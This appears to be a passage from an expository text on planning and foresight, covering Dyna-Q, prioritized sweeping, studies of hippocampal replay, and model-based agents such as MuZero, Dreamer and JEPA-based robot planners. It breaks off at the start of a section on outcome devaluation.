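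*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers had traditionally taken success after a change in either rewards or routes as a sign of model-based learning. A planner should adapt to both changes, and a learner with cached values to neither. A learner with a successor representation, which stores forecasts of future states, should adapt only to changed rewards. People adapted to both but did significantly better with changed rewards, which suggests a mixture of planning and stored forecasts.

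Another explanation is that people plan but learn about rewards faster than about routes. Momennejad and colleagues tested this by putting a new reward, like the ignored oats, in a place that participants had learned to avoid. People who plan this way should have coped easily, because only a reward had changed. But participants did about as badly as they had when routes changed, which counts against the explanation.

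A larger experiment found the opposite. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 520 people searched for rewards in ten-state environments. Among the 130 low-risk drinkers who searched a virtual apartment for cash, the odds of switching to the new best path were more than a thousand times as high after a reward change as after a route change. After a route change, they switched no more often than in a control condition where the best path had stayed the same. But they adapted to rewards in neglected places about as well as to other reward changes, so the planner that learns routes slowly is again a possible explanation.

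Musial and colleagues prefer the explanation that people use a successor representation. People would build it as if they chose at random at every junction, so it would include paths they don't usually take. This model fitted participants' choices somewhat better than the slow-learning planner. Participants also responded faster after route changes (529 milliseconds on average) than after reward changes (576), which is hard to explain if they were working through the new routes. But the researchers proposed the successor-representation explanation after seeing the results, and they accept that the data don't rule out the planner.

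A learner that relies on stored forecasts could also correct them by replaying memories before it has to choose. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* proposes this combination and cites evidence that people who are distracted while choosing can still adapt to changed rewards.

These possibilities make it harder to interpret the older experiments in which an animal stops working for food it no longer wants. Carvalho and colleagues point out that those experiments effectively changed only the rewards, so either a planner or a successor representation could explain the results.

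### A checklist for foresight

An agent can meet some of the following conditions without meeting them all, so foresight comes in degrees.

1. The agent has predictions about what would follow each of at least two actions it could take. Expecting food when a bell rings is not enough.
2. The predictions identify particular outcomes. A cached value gives only a total.
3. The agent assesses those outcomes by their current worth to it. A planner that has stored "room 1 brings 4" fails this condition when the cheese loses its worth, even though it looks ahead.
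4. When one step of a route changes, the agent can revise its predictions for earlier actions without repeating them. A successor representation alone fails here, so it gives the agent foresight about where its usual behaviour leads but not about new routes.
5. The assessment affects which action the agent performs. Memories that the agent could consult but never does make no difference to its choice.

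## Planning between choices and planning at the moment of choice

An agent with a model can use it to plan before it has to choose an action or when it faces the choice. Similarly, a walker can study a map at home and memorise which way to go at each fork, or carry the map and check it at every fork. Both count as planning in reinforcement learning because the agent uses a model to produce or improve a policy. In background planning, the agent simulates experience with its model and uses the results to improve stored values or a stored policy. When it later reaches a state, it only has to look up what to do. In decision-time planning, the agent starts planning when it reaches a state, stops once it has picked an action, and starts again in the next state.

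Programs that play board games usually plan at decision time, because they have seconds or minutes for each move. Gerald Tesauro found that his backgammon program, TD-Gammon, made better moves the deeper it searched but took longer over each one. An agent that must react at once is usually better off planning in the background. The two also combine easily, since an agent can store what it works out at decision time instead of throwing it away. (Among programs that learn their own models, Dreamer improves its policy in the background and MuZero searches before each move.)

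### How Dyna-Q learns from imagined steps

The computer scientist Richard Sutton introduced Dyna in 1990 as a design for agents that learn a model of the world while they act in it, and plan with that model as they go. Dyna-Q is a simple version with two tables. One holds the action values, Q(s, a), as in Q-learning. The other is the model, which holds the reward and next state that the agent last observed for each action it has tried in each state. At every real step, the agent does the following:

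1. It acts. In the current state *s* it usually takes the action *a* with the highest value, and occasionally takes one at random.
2. It updates the value. It observes the reward *r* and the next state *s′* and applies the Q-learning rule to Q(s, a).
3. It updates the model by writing *r* and *s′* into the entry for *s* and *a*, over whatever was there before.
4. It replays *n* imagined steps. For each one, it picks at random a state it has visited and an action it has taken there, looks up the reward and next state in the model, and applies the Q-learning rule again.

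Without the last two lines, this is ordinary Q-learning. Real and imagined steps go through the same rule and change the same table. (A model that keeps only the latest observation suits a world where an action always has the same result. In a less regular world, the agent would have to count how often each result occurred.)

In the two-room maze, the Q-learner valued "take cheese" at 2 and "left" at 0 after its first trip to the cheese. A Dyna-Q rat has the same values after that trip, but it also has a model that contains both steps. If it imagines turning left, the error is 0 + 2 − 0 = 2, and "left" rises to 1 before the rat makes a second trip. With enough replay, both values get close to 4 after one real trip.

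A standard textbook demonstration uses a larger maze of 47 squares, with a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. On the first trip, every agent wandered for about 1,700 steps before it reached the goal. An agent with no imagined steps then needed about 25 trips to do nearly as well as possible. An agent with 5 imagined steps per real step needed about five trips, and one with 50 needed three. Without planning, each trip extended the learned route one square back from the goal. With 50 imagined steps, the learned route reached almost back to the start during the second trip, while the agent was still wandering near the start.

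The agent saves these trips by computing more. With 50 imagined steps for every real step, it makes 51 updates instead of one. The comparison also somewhat overstates Dyna-Q's advantage, because some model-free methods pass a reward back over several steps at once and would have done better than one-step Q-learning.

Replay also can't correct a model that has gone out of date. In another maze, the agent had to go around the left side of a barrier for the first 3,000 steps, and then a shorter way opened on the right. Dyna-Q never found it. Its model still had a wall there, so the more it planned, the less likely it was to try the right side. A variant called Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut because it adds a bonus of κ√τ to the imagined reward for an action, where τ is the number of time steps since the agent last took that action in the real maze and κ is a small constant. The bonus grows until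 a long-neglected action is worth trying again.

### Working backward from a surprise

Dyna-Q wastes much of its replay because it picks steps at random. After the first trip through the 47-square maze, only the final move into the goal has a value above 0. If the agent replays almost any other move, the error is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, so no value changes.

Prioritized sweeping replays the table entries that need the largest corrections first. The agent keeps these entries in a queue, ordered by the size of the correction. It updates the first entry, then uses its model to find the actions that lead to that entry's state. If the new value would change the entry for any of these actions by more than a small threshold, the agent adds that entry to the queue. Corrections spread backward through the table from a surprising result until the remaining ones fall below the threshold. On maze problems, prioritized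 sweeping often finds the best route five to ten times as fast as random replay.

Now return to the rat whose cheese lost its worth away from the maze, when "left" and "take cheese" were both at 4 and "right" was at 3. Its model still holds a reward of 4 for taking the cheese, so it must correct that entry to 0 before replay can help. Plain Dyna-Q can do this only by eating the cheese in room 1 again. An agent whose model also records that the food in room 1 *is cheese* can make the correction offline, and can then sweep backward from it with a learning rate of 0.5:

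| Backward sweep | Error on taking the cheese | "Take cheese" becomes | Error on turning left | "Left" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 − 4 = −4 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 4 = −2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 3 = −2 | 2 |

When the rat returns to the junction, it turns right without another trip to the cheese, whereas the Q-learner needed three bad trips to bring the value of "left" down to 2. At the junction, the rat only compares a stored 2 for left with a stored 3 for right, although an observer might conclude that it had looked ahead. If the experimenter had put it back immediately, with no time for replay, it would have turned left.

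A decision-time planner needs time and attention when it chooses, but doesn't need the interval between choices. An experimenter can therefore try to distinguish it from a planner that works between choices by interfering with one period or the other.

### Changing people's minds offline

Gershman, Markman and Otto tested this with students in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*. In the first phase, participants learned that choosing picture A led to a green screen and choosing picture B led to a blue one. In the second, they chose between A and B for money, and A paid 2 cents while B paid 1. In the third, they started directly on the green or blue screen and chose between two more pictures. Choices on the green screen paid 1 or 2 cents, and choices on the blue screen paid 10 or 25. In the final phase, they chose between A and B again, without seeing what they earned.

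If participants used what they learned about the blue screen to revise their view of B, they should have chosen B more often at the end. Some participants also had to count high-pitched tones, either while learning about the second screens or while making the final choices.

| Experiment and condition | Chose B in phase 2 | Chose B in phase 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no tones | 12% | 56% |
| 1: tones in phase 3 | 11% | 41% |
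| 2: tones in phase 3, 50 trials instead of 30 | 10% | 54% |
| 3: tones in phase 3, no rest | 12% | 40% |
| 3: tones in phase 3, then a three-minute rest | 11% | 54% |
| 4A: no tones | 17% | 55% |
| 4A: tones in phase 4 | 12% | 46% |
| 4B: no tones | 10% | 46% |
| 4B: tones in phase 4 | 8% | 48% |

Counting tones while learning about the second screens reduced the switch to B. Either extra trials or three minutes of sitting quietly and listening to Prokofiev made up for this, although the rest gave participants no new information about the rewards. Counting tones during the final choices made no significant difference. Gershman and colleagues produced a similar pattern with a simulated Dyna agent by assuming that the tones reduced replay and the rest increased it.

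Switching to B was a mistake, because participants earned money only for the first choice in the final phase, and A still paid more. Gershman and colleagues use this mistake as evidence for replay. People who planned correctly over that single step would have stayed with A, whereas if replay had raised B's cached value, they would favour B however many steps lay ahead.

Participants may instead have planned two steps ahead because they misunderstood the task. To test this, the researchers told participants in Experiment 4B that their earnings did not depend on second-stage choices, but participants still switched to B. The researchers also argue that the tones should have impaired planning at the moment of choice. That argument is weaker than it looks, because participants only had to recall that B led to the blue screen and that the blue screen paid well, which may be easy enough to do while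 counting. The effect of resting is harder to explain as planning during the final choices, although rest may also help people remember rewards they learned while distracted. Gershman and colleagues accept that their data don't rule out every alternative.

### Looking ahead while choosing

People also seem to look ahead at the moment of choice. Researchers scanned 20 people's brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) while they played a variant of the two-step task, a standard way to separate habit from planning. Each round began with a choice between two faces or between two tools. One face and one tool led to a pair of scenes, and the other face and tool led to a pair of body parts. Participants then chose one picture from that pair, which could win them money. Someone who considered where each picture led would apply what they learned from the faces to the next choice between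 tools, while someone who relied on a separate cached value for each picture would not.

Scenes and body parts activate different brain regions, so the researchers could look for signs of the coming pictures while a person was still making the first choice. They measured this activity on 68 rounds in which the second pair never appeared, so that they would not mistake a response to seeing the pictures for anticipation. In people whose choices carried over more between faces and tools, the region for the category they had chosen (scenes or body parts) was more active relative to the other region.

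This is direct but modest evidence that flexible choosing goes together with thinking about what comes next. The correlation rests on 20 people (p = 0.036). Because it compares the chosen destination with the rejected one, it could also partly reflect people picturing a destination they had already settled on. The study also found that, within individuals, rounds with more of this anticipatory activity were ones where signals in part of the frontal cortex more closely followed the values a planner would compute (p = 0.041).

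### Replay in the hippocampus

Recordings from rats come closer to showing the imagined steps themselves. During rest and pauses in a task, place cells, which mark a rat's position, also fire in sequences that trace a path the rat isn't running. Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018) review this "replay" in *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* and find evidence that it is involved in both maintaining memories and making decisions.

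Some replay looks like background planning. Gershman and colleagues point out that replay in sleeping rats coincides with activity in the ventral striatum, part of the system that neuroscientists associate with cached values. Dyna would need a connection like this for imagined steps to train the cached values.

Other sequences look more like planning at the moment of choice. Rats often pause at a fork and turn their heads one way and then the other, which psychologists call vicarious trial and error. The rat may be imagining each path in turn. Gershman and colleagues cite recordings by Johnson and Redish (2007), among others, in which place cells fire in order along a path that the rat anticipates. *The hippocampus as a generative model* describes sequences that predict where a rat in an open arena will go next, and some that seem to represent the options at a decision point. But it also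 describes replay that did not match the rat's next choice and was instead biased towards places that had held rewards before or that the rat had not visited recently.

Researchers disagree about how much replay has to do with planning. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* presents a model that reproduces many findings about replay without assuming that it serves to improve choices. In *The role of experience in prioritizing hippocampal replay*, Huelin Gorriz, Takigawa and Bendor (2023) recorded hippocampal activity in male rats that ran on two tracks. During sleep, the rats replayed a track more often the more laps they had run on it, and less often if it was already familiar. This would be a sensible way to preserve new memories, whether or not the rats used them to plan.

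In people, replay may serve different purposes before and after a choice. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful. After seeing the result, they replayed the paths they had visited less in the recent past.

An animal that plans with its memories can't go through all of them, so it needs a way to select which ones to recall. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* gives the example of a bird that sees a peanut and would not benefit from recalling every peanut it had ever encountered. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* links replay during rest to replanning in people. Drawing on prioritized sweeping, it proposes that a large prediction error, positive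 or negative, triggers the replay.

Mattar and Daw (2018) propose a more general rule in *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*. Their simulated agent replays the step that would earn it the most extra reward through better choices later. This benefit is gain multiplied by need, where gain is how much the update would improve the agent's choices at a place, and need is how much the agent can expect to be there in the future. When a rat has just found an unexpected reward, gain is high for the places leading to it, and replay runs backward, much as in prioritized sweeping. When the rat is about to set off, need is high for the places just ahead, and replay runs forward. In the simulations, without the need term, the agent scattered its updates instead of following one path onward.

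The theory applies only to environments the animal already knows, so it can't explain how replay might help a rat look for a shortcut. *Exploring replay* (Antonov and Dayan, 2025) extends it to agents that are uncertain about their surroundings and use offline replay to plan what to explore.

None of these recordings establishes that replay changes what the animal does. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* predicts that it should, but explains that this is hard to test because the animal's intentions and past behaviour also affect what it replays. For example, a rat may replay the left path because it has already decided to take it. *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays* (Tong, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that replay changed as animals adapted to new reward sizes in a maze, but the two could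 change together without replay causing the adaptation.

### Which kind of planning is foresight?

Suppose the cheese loses its value, and a decision-time planner and a Dyna rat that has had time to replay both turn right on their first trip afterward. It isn't obvious that both turns show foresight.

The decision-time planner has the simpler claim to foresight, because it chooses this turn by imagining what will follow. At the junction, it predicts unwanted cheese on the left and carrots on the right, so it turns right. The Dyna rat turns right because its stored value for that turn is 3, compared with 2 for left. If the rats' appetite for cheese came back on the way to the junction, the planner would turn left, but the Dyna rat would still turn right because its stored values would reflect its earlier lack of appetite.

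A defender of background planning can reply that the Dyna rat also turns because of cheese it imagined, though it did the imagining earlier. A commuter who works out at breakfast which road to avoid, and avoids it that evening without thinking about it again, has surely used foresight. The computation isn't much different either. A search at decision time breaks down into one-step updates like Dyna's, and it also ends by comparing numbers. If a search counts as foresight when it finishes a second before the choice, it's hard to see why finishing an hour before should disqualify it.

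This is a good reply to the claim that timing alone settles the matter, but it doesn't address the returning appetite. The commuter remembers that the road is closed and would change plans on hearing that it had reopened. The stored value of 2 doesn't include the reason behind it. The Dyna rat's model does, but the rat doesn't consult its model when it chooses.

Another argument for background planning is that the rat tested the act before performing it. It imagined turning left, and because the imagined result was bad, it never had to make the trip. Dennett's Popperian creatures are supposed to gain this advantage, and Godfrey-Smith's strict definition requires offline testing.

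The most serious objection is that a rat could make the same choice in the same way without having tested anything. A second rat with no model, given a copy of the Dyna rat's table of values, would also turn right because 3 is more than 2. If its turn shows foresight, then so might an inborn reflex that happens to be well adjusted. Dyna-Q's imagined steps are also unlike weighing up a route. It draws them at random from its past, and as Sutton points out, this kind of planning considers single actions and never whole sequences.

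The defender can answer that the two rats differ in their history and in what they can do next. The Dyna rat did the testing and can test again when the food changes, while the Q-learner keeps its old values until it has bad trips of its own. That seems right, but it means the Dyna rat uses foresight during replay, when it imagines the worthless cheese, and its later turn carries out the result. At the junction, it has no more foresight than the Q-learner about anything that has changed since its last replay.

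This means foresight can vary from one act to the next, as well as between kinds of creature. If Mattar and Daw are right, the same process updates values both when a rat is resting and when it is about to move. The rat could then choose one turn based on an earlier replay and the next after imagining where both paths lead.

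## Agents that plan in a model they have learned

Dyna-Q's table of remembered steps is a good enough model for a maze of 47 squares, but Go has far too many positions for a table, and a robot's camera almost never takes the same picture twice. Engineers can write the model by hand, as DeepMind did for its game-playing program AlphaZero, or a neural network can learn it, as in the later agents MuZero and Dreamer. What a network learns to predict depends on its training objective, so two agents that plan with learned models can model very different things.

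### From AlphaZero to MuZero

AlphaZero learns Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. It combines a simulator of the game with a neural network that takes a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, list three ways AlphaZero's search depends on the rules. The simulator supplies the position that follows each move, removes illegal moves and recognises the end of the game.

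The same paper introduced MuZero, which replaces the simulator with a neural network that has three parts:

- The representation function turns the agent's recent observations into a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and predicts a policy and a value.

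MuZero still gets a list of the legal moves in the real position. In imagined positions it can consider illegal moves, but the network quickly learns to give them almost no probability because they never occur in its training games. An imagined game can also continue past its end, and the network learns in training to keep predicting the same result.

### How MuZero chooses a move

When MuZero chooses a move in Go, its representation function turns the last eight board positions into a hidden state, which becomes the root of a search tree. Each branch is an action, and each further node is a hidden state that the dynamics function has predicted. MuZero then runs 800 simulations, each of which normally adds a node.

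A simulation begins with selection. Starting at the root, it moves down the tree until it comes to an action that no earlier simulation has tried there. At each node it takes the action with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value from earlier simulations that took action *a*, and N(s, a) is the number of those simulations. P(s, a), the policy prior, is the probability that the prediction function gave the action before any simulation tried it. The sum is the total number of visits to all the actions at that node, and c starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly. The first term favours actions that have led to high values so far, while the second favours actions with a high prior and few visits.

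In a simple example, only two moves are worth considering, and values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. Of the ten simulations that have gone through the root, eight took move A, which has a prior of 0.7 and an average value of 0.5, and two took move B, which has a prior of 0.3 and an average value of 0.6. A's score is 0.5 + 0.31 = 0.81 and B's is 0.6 + 0.40 = 1.00, so the next simulation takes B.

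When a simulation reaches an untried action, MuZero expands the tree by applying the dynamics function once to get a new hidden state, then the prediction function to get that state's policy and value. Older forms of Monte Carlo tree search evaluated a new position by playing random moves from it, but MuZero uses the predicted value.

In the last stage, backup, the program passes the new value back up the path and updates the averages and visit counts. In games with rewards along the way, it also adds the predicted rewards and discounts later ones. If this simulation ended in a state with a value of 0.3, B's average falls to (2 × 0.6 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.5. B's score is now 0.81 and A's is 0.82, so the next simulation goes back to A.

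After the last simulation, MuZero uses the visit counts at the root to set the probability of each move. If 600 simulations took A and 200 took B, it plays A with a probability of 75 per cent. Lowering a setting called the temperature makes the most visited move more likely. In Atari games, the researchers lowered it from 1 to 0.25 during training, and at 0.25 the same counts would give A a probability of about 99 per cent. Visit counts are more reliable than average values, because one lucky simulation can give a rarely tried move a high average.

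### What the network learns from a game

MuZero trains on stretches of games it has stored. It encodes the position at the start of a stretch, then applies the dynamics function five times, using the moves it really played. At the start and after each step, it compares its predictions with targets from the stored game:

| Prediction | Target |
|---|---|
| Reward | The reward that actually arrived |
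| Value | In board games, the final result; in Atari, the next *n* rewards plus the search's estimate of what followed |
| Policy | Each move's share of the visits in the search at that position |

The Atari value target, with *u* for a reward and ν for the value that the search computed, is:

z_t = u_{t+1} + γu_{t+2} + … + γⁿ⁻¹u_{t+n} + γⁿν_{t+n}

Training adjusts all three functions together to reduce the combined error. The policy target trains the network to match the result of its own search, so the next search begins with better guesses. Planning therefore helps MuZero both choose moves and improve its stored policy.

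The hidden states can take any form as long as they lead to the right rewards, values and policies, because none of the targets is a picture of the board. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent "can invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

### MuZero's results and descendants

In 2019, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, though it had to learn how the games worked. It also set a new record on 57 Atari video games, with a median score of 2,041 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100. R2D2, the best model-free agent at the time, scored 1,921. A version of MuZero that repeatedly ran new searches on games it had already played reached a median of 731 from 200 million frames of play, while the best model-free agent with the same amount of experience scored 431.

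Searching for longer helped much more in Go than in Atari. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the Go program with searches of about a tenth of a second, but it played better with longer searches, up to 10 seconds per move, and matched a program that searched using the real rules. In Atari the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the agent played well even when it followed the policy network without searching.

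Later versions removed some of MuZero's restrictions. *MiniZero* (2023), a comparison of these methods, lists Sampled MuZero for continuous actions, such as joint movements, and Stochastic MuZero for environments with chance events. EfficientZero learns from less experience, and Gumbel MuZero learns with less search. Researchers are still changing what the search works on. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) divides the hidden state into slots for objects, while *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) searches over subgoals that take different numbers of steps to reach.

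### Dreamer practises in imagination

Dreamer also learns a model with hidden states, but it plans in the background, as Dyna does. Dyna trains on both real and imagined steps, whereas Dreamer trains its policy only on imagined experience and uses real experience to train its model.

*MuDreamer* (2024) describes the training of three networks. The world model learns from stored experience to predict the next hidden state, the reward and whether the episode will continue. It must also rebuild the camera or screen image from its hidden state, so the state has to keep information about what the agent saw. The other two networks are the actor, which is the policy, and the critic, which estimates values.

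To train its actor and critic, Dreamer starts from a state it has visited in the real environment. The actor picks an action, the world model predicts the next hidden state and reward, and the actor picks again. Suppose an imagined sequence brings rewards of 0, 0 and 1, the critic gives the state at the end a value of 5, and γ is 0.9. The return is then 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 5, or about 4.5. If the critic had valued the starting state at 4, training raises that estimate and makes the actor more likely to choose those actions. The full method blends returns that stop after different numbers of steps. In the real environment, Dreamer encodes what it observes and takes the action the actor picks.

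The second version of Dreamer reached human-level scores on Atari games. The DayDreamer project used the original method to train four physical robots, which learned to walk or handle objects without separate tuning for each robot (*Driving into the Future*, 2023). *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* in April 2025, reported that the third version outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks with the same settings throughout. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, with no human play to learn from. This is hard to learn by trial and error because rewards are rare. According to Scientific American (2025), Dreamer needed about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond, while expert players need 20 to 30 minutes.

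Dreamer 4 followed in September 2025. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained its world model on recorded video and actions, then trained the policy inside that model. The agent obtained diamonds without practising in the real game. Dreamer normally follows a single imagined future from each starting state, so it may miss others that were equally possible. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) tries to widen the range of imagined futures in which the agent practises.

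### Robots that plan towards a picture

Some recent robots plan with a model that doesn't predict reward. They use a design that the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA encodes an image as a set of numerical features and learns to predict the features of the next image rather than its pixels.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) shows how a robot arm can use such a model. The researchers first trained an encoder on over a million hours of video, then used a small amount of robot data to train a predictor that takes the arm's actions into account. They specify a task with a picture of the desired result. The system encodes that picture and the current camera image, samples many sequences of actions, and predicts the features each sequence would lead to. It scores each sequence by the total difference between its predicted features and those of the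 goal picture, then samples again around the sequences with the smallest differences, and repeats this several times. The arm carries out the first action of the best sequence, and the system takes a new image and plans again.

*RoboJEPA* (2026) uses the same procedure with a larger predictor and more training data. *H-JEPA* (2026) stacks several models that predict over longer and longer timescales. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, also train the features to carry information about the robot's actions and physical position. Their planner succeeded in 100 per cent of trials on a simple two-room navigation task, 98 per cent on a block-pushing task, and 87 per cent on a task with a cube. *WA-JEPA* (2026) uses the difference between the predicted scene and the goal to correct the planned actions before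 the system moves.

### What the learned model is a model of

Dreamer's model has to account for the whole image and a JEPA's for its features, but MuZero's has to account only for rewards, values and policies. It may seem odd to call that a model of Go at all. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such a model can be enough. They start from the right-hand side of Bellman's equation, which takes a value for each possible next state and computes a value for the present one. Write T_π for this calculation in the real environment under policy π, and T̃_π for the same calculation in the model. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of value estimates 𝒱, if

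T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱.

A planner that uses only those policies and estimates gets the same results from the model as it would from the real environment. Each new policy or estimate adds another condition, and if the sets include every possible one, only a perfect model satisfies all the conditions.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, relax the condition so that the model only has to give each policy its correct long-run value. Many models can meet this condition, even when the set of policies includes every policy. If part of the environment, such as the background of an image, does not affect any value, the model can predict any changes to it. The researchers prove that the best policy in any of these models is also the best in the real environment. They also show that, under mild assumptions, training MuZero reduces an upper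 limit on the model's error by this standard. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the approach as accepting a model that predicts observations incorrectly as long as its values are correct.

The guarantee covers only the reward that the model was built for. For example, the rat's maze could have a third door, leading to a room with a drink worth 4. A model could swap this room with the cheese room, predicting the drink on the left and the cheese behind the new door. Because both are worth 4, the model would still give every policy the right value, and a rat that planned with it would get as much reward as possible. But if the cheese then lost its worth, the rat would turn left for the drink and find cheese, even after correcting the reward for cheese to 0. A model with hidden states could use one state for both rooms, so it would have no separate reward for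 cheese to correct.

### Does MuZero's model evaluate unfamiliar plans?

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how close MuZero comes to the ideal of proper value equivalence. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. For various sequences of actions, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the environment would give.

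The model evaluated the agent's own policy very accurately over one or two steps. Errors grew with longer sequences, so the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced its training data. It was even less accurate for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the cart and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also gave very inaccurate value estimates for the policies that the same agents arrived at later. These errors limit planning, because a search can't find a better policy if the model's estimate of that policy's value is wrong.

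He and colleagues then had the agents search without the policy prior, giving every action the same initial probability, and without the value network's estimates, so the search had to rely on the model. On the cart task, this did much worse than the same search with a perfect model. On the spacecraft task and Breakout, it failed completely. When they restored the prior, search improved on the policy network in the cart and spacecraft tasks, though by much less than with a perfect model, and did not improve on it in Breakout.

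So the prior both saves time and keeps the search among actions the agent already tends to take, where the model is most accurate. This may also help explain how MuZero's Go model could support searches a hundred times as long as those in training, since the longer searches used the prior too. He and colleagues used three fairly simple tasks, and they caution that models with additional training objectives may behave differently.

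Agents that practise inside a learned model face a similar difficulty, because their policy changes during practice and starts to visit states on which the model has had little training. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, a robot-training method that deals with this by running the updated policy and training the model on the results.

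### Removing or shortening the search

If MuZero's model is reliable mainly for familiar actions, its search may contribute less than its reputation suggests. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed the search from different stages of MuZero on eight tasks, including playing Atari games, controlling simulated bodies, solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and playing Go on a small board. In the table, an untrained policy scores 0 and the complete MuZero scores 100.

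| Where the agent used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead to compute training targets) | 46.7 |
| To compute training targets | 68.5 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both | 90.3 |
| For both, and to choose actions after training | 100 |

Search helped mostly during training. An agent that searched during training but not afterward scored about nine tenths as high as one that kept searching. Only small-board Go and Acrobot, a swinging two-jointed arm, gained much from search after training. Limiting the search tree to two steps during training made little difference on most tasks, and agents still scored reasonably well even in Sokoban and Go.

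Extra search could also lower performance. On the seven tasks other than Go, the agents trained with 10 to 50 simulations per move, and the median score fell by 4.7 points when Hamrick and colleagues gave them 625 at test time. Breadth-first search, which tries every action instead of concentrating on likely ones, made performance collapse even with a perfect simulator. The value network was probably the cause in that case, because its estimates seem to be poor for positions that the policy rarely reaches.

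The researchers also tested whether planning helps in unfamiliar mazes, using a simplified Pac-Man game. The agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then played in new ones. Searching with the learned model improved their performance very slightly up to 125 simulations, but more simulations made it worse. A perfect simulator helped more, but the agents still scored far below what they would have reached by training on the new mazes.

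In most of these games, a trained MuZero is more like the rested Dyna rat than like a planner that works everything out at the junction. It did its useful planning during training, and the results are stored in its policy network. Hamrick and colleagues add that many popular test environments may not require much reasoning.

### Changing the aim

An agent's surroundings can change while its goal stays the same, as when it enters a new maze. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested MuZero separately on new surroundings and new goals. For new surroundings, they used 16 video games that generate new levels. MuZero did better on unseen levels than a Q-learning agent with the same network architecture. It improved further when its model was trained to predict or reconstruct the agent's observations as well as reward.

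To test whether agents could adapt to new aims, Anand and colleagues trained them on 45 tasks for a simulated robot arm, then tested them on tasks with different reward functions. Planning and the additional predictions helped less here, and the researchers concluded that transfer to new tasks "remains a challenge". So an agent may need a model that represents more than reward to adapt to a new aim, but such a model doesn't seem to be enough.

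The checklist for foresight separates the three kinds of agent as follows.

| Condition | MuZero | Dreamer | Goal-picture planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts what would follow each of several actions | Yes, in every search | Only in imagined practice | Yes, before every action |
| Predicts particular outcomes | Its training doesn't require this | Yes, in enough detail to rebuild an image | Yes, as image features |
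| Assesses outcomes by their current worth | No, by the reward it trained on | Only after retraining | Yes, by distance from the current goal picture |
| Can revise earlier steps when one step changes | As far as the search reaches, once the model has learned the change | After more imagined practice | Within the length of its plan, once the model has learned the change |
| Acts on the assessment | Yes, though it often changes little after training | Through the stored policy | Yes |

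MuZero is the best game player of the three, but it fails the third condition and may fail the second. If its designers changed the aim to losing at Go, its search would still look for winning moves, because the value network at every new node estimates the chance of winning. Swapping the signs of the values would fix this, since the new aim is the exact opposite of the old one. Switching to an aim such as making a symmetrical pattern on the board would be harder. The hidden states may contain enough information to identify symmetrical patterns, but training did not require them to, and the agent would have to learn a new value for every position.

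Dreamer's model is better suited to a new goal. Given a new way to score the states its model predicts, Dreamer could retrain its actor on imagined experience alone, provided that the model's training data covered the relevant parts of the world. Until it was retrained, the actor would keep acting towards the old goal.

If someone replaces a robot's goal picture between actions, the robot plans its next actions towards the new goal without retraining. The goal must be something a picture can show and a short plan can reach, and an engineer still has to supply it.

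## Outcome devaluation as a test of goal-directed action

An engineer can inspect MuZero to check whether it searched before it moved, but psychologists have to infer from a rat's behaviour why it presses a lever. The press is a goal-directed action if the rat presses because it knows that pressing brings food and it wants the food now. It is a habit if the sight of the lever triggers it, whatever the food is now worth to the rat. The main way to tell goal-directed actions from habits is outcome devaluation, the experiment behind the example of the worthless cheese in the two-room maze.

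### Training, devaluation and a test without food

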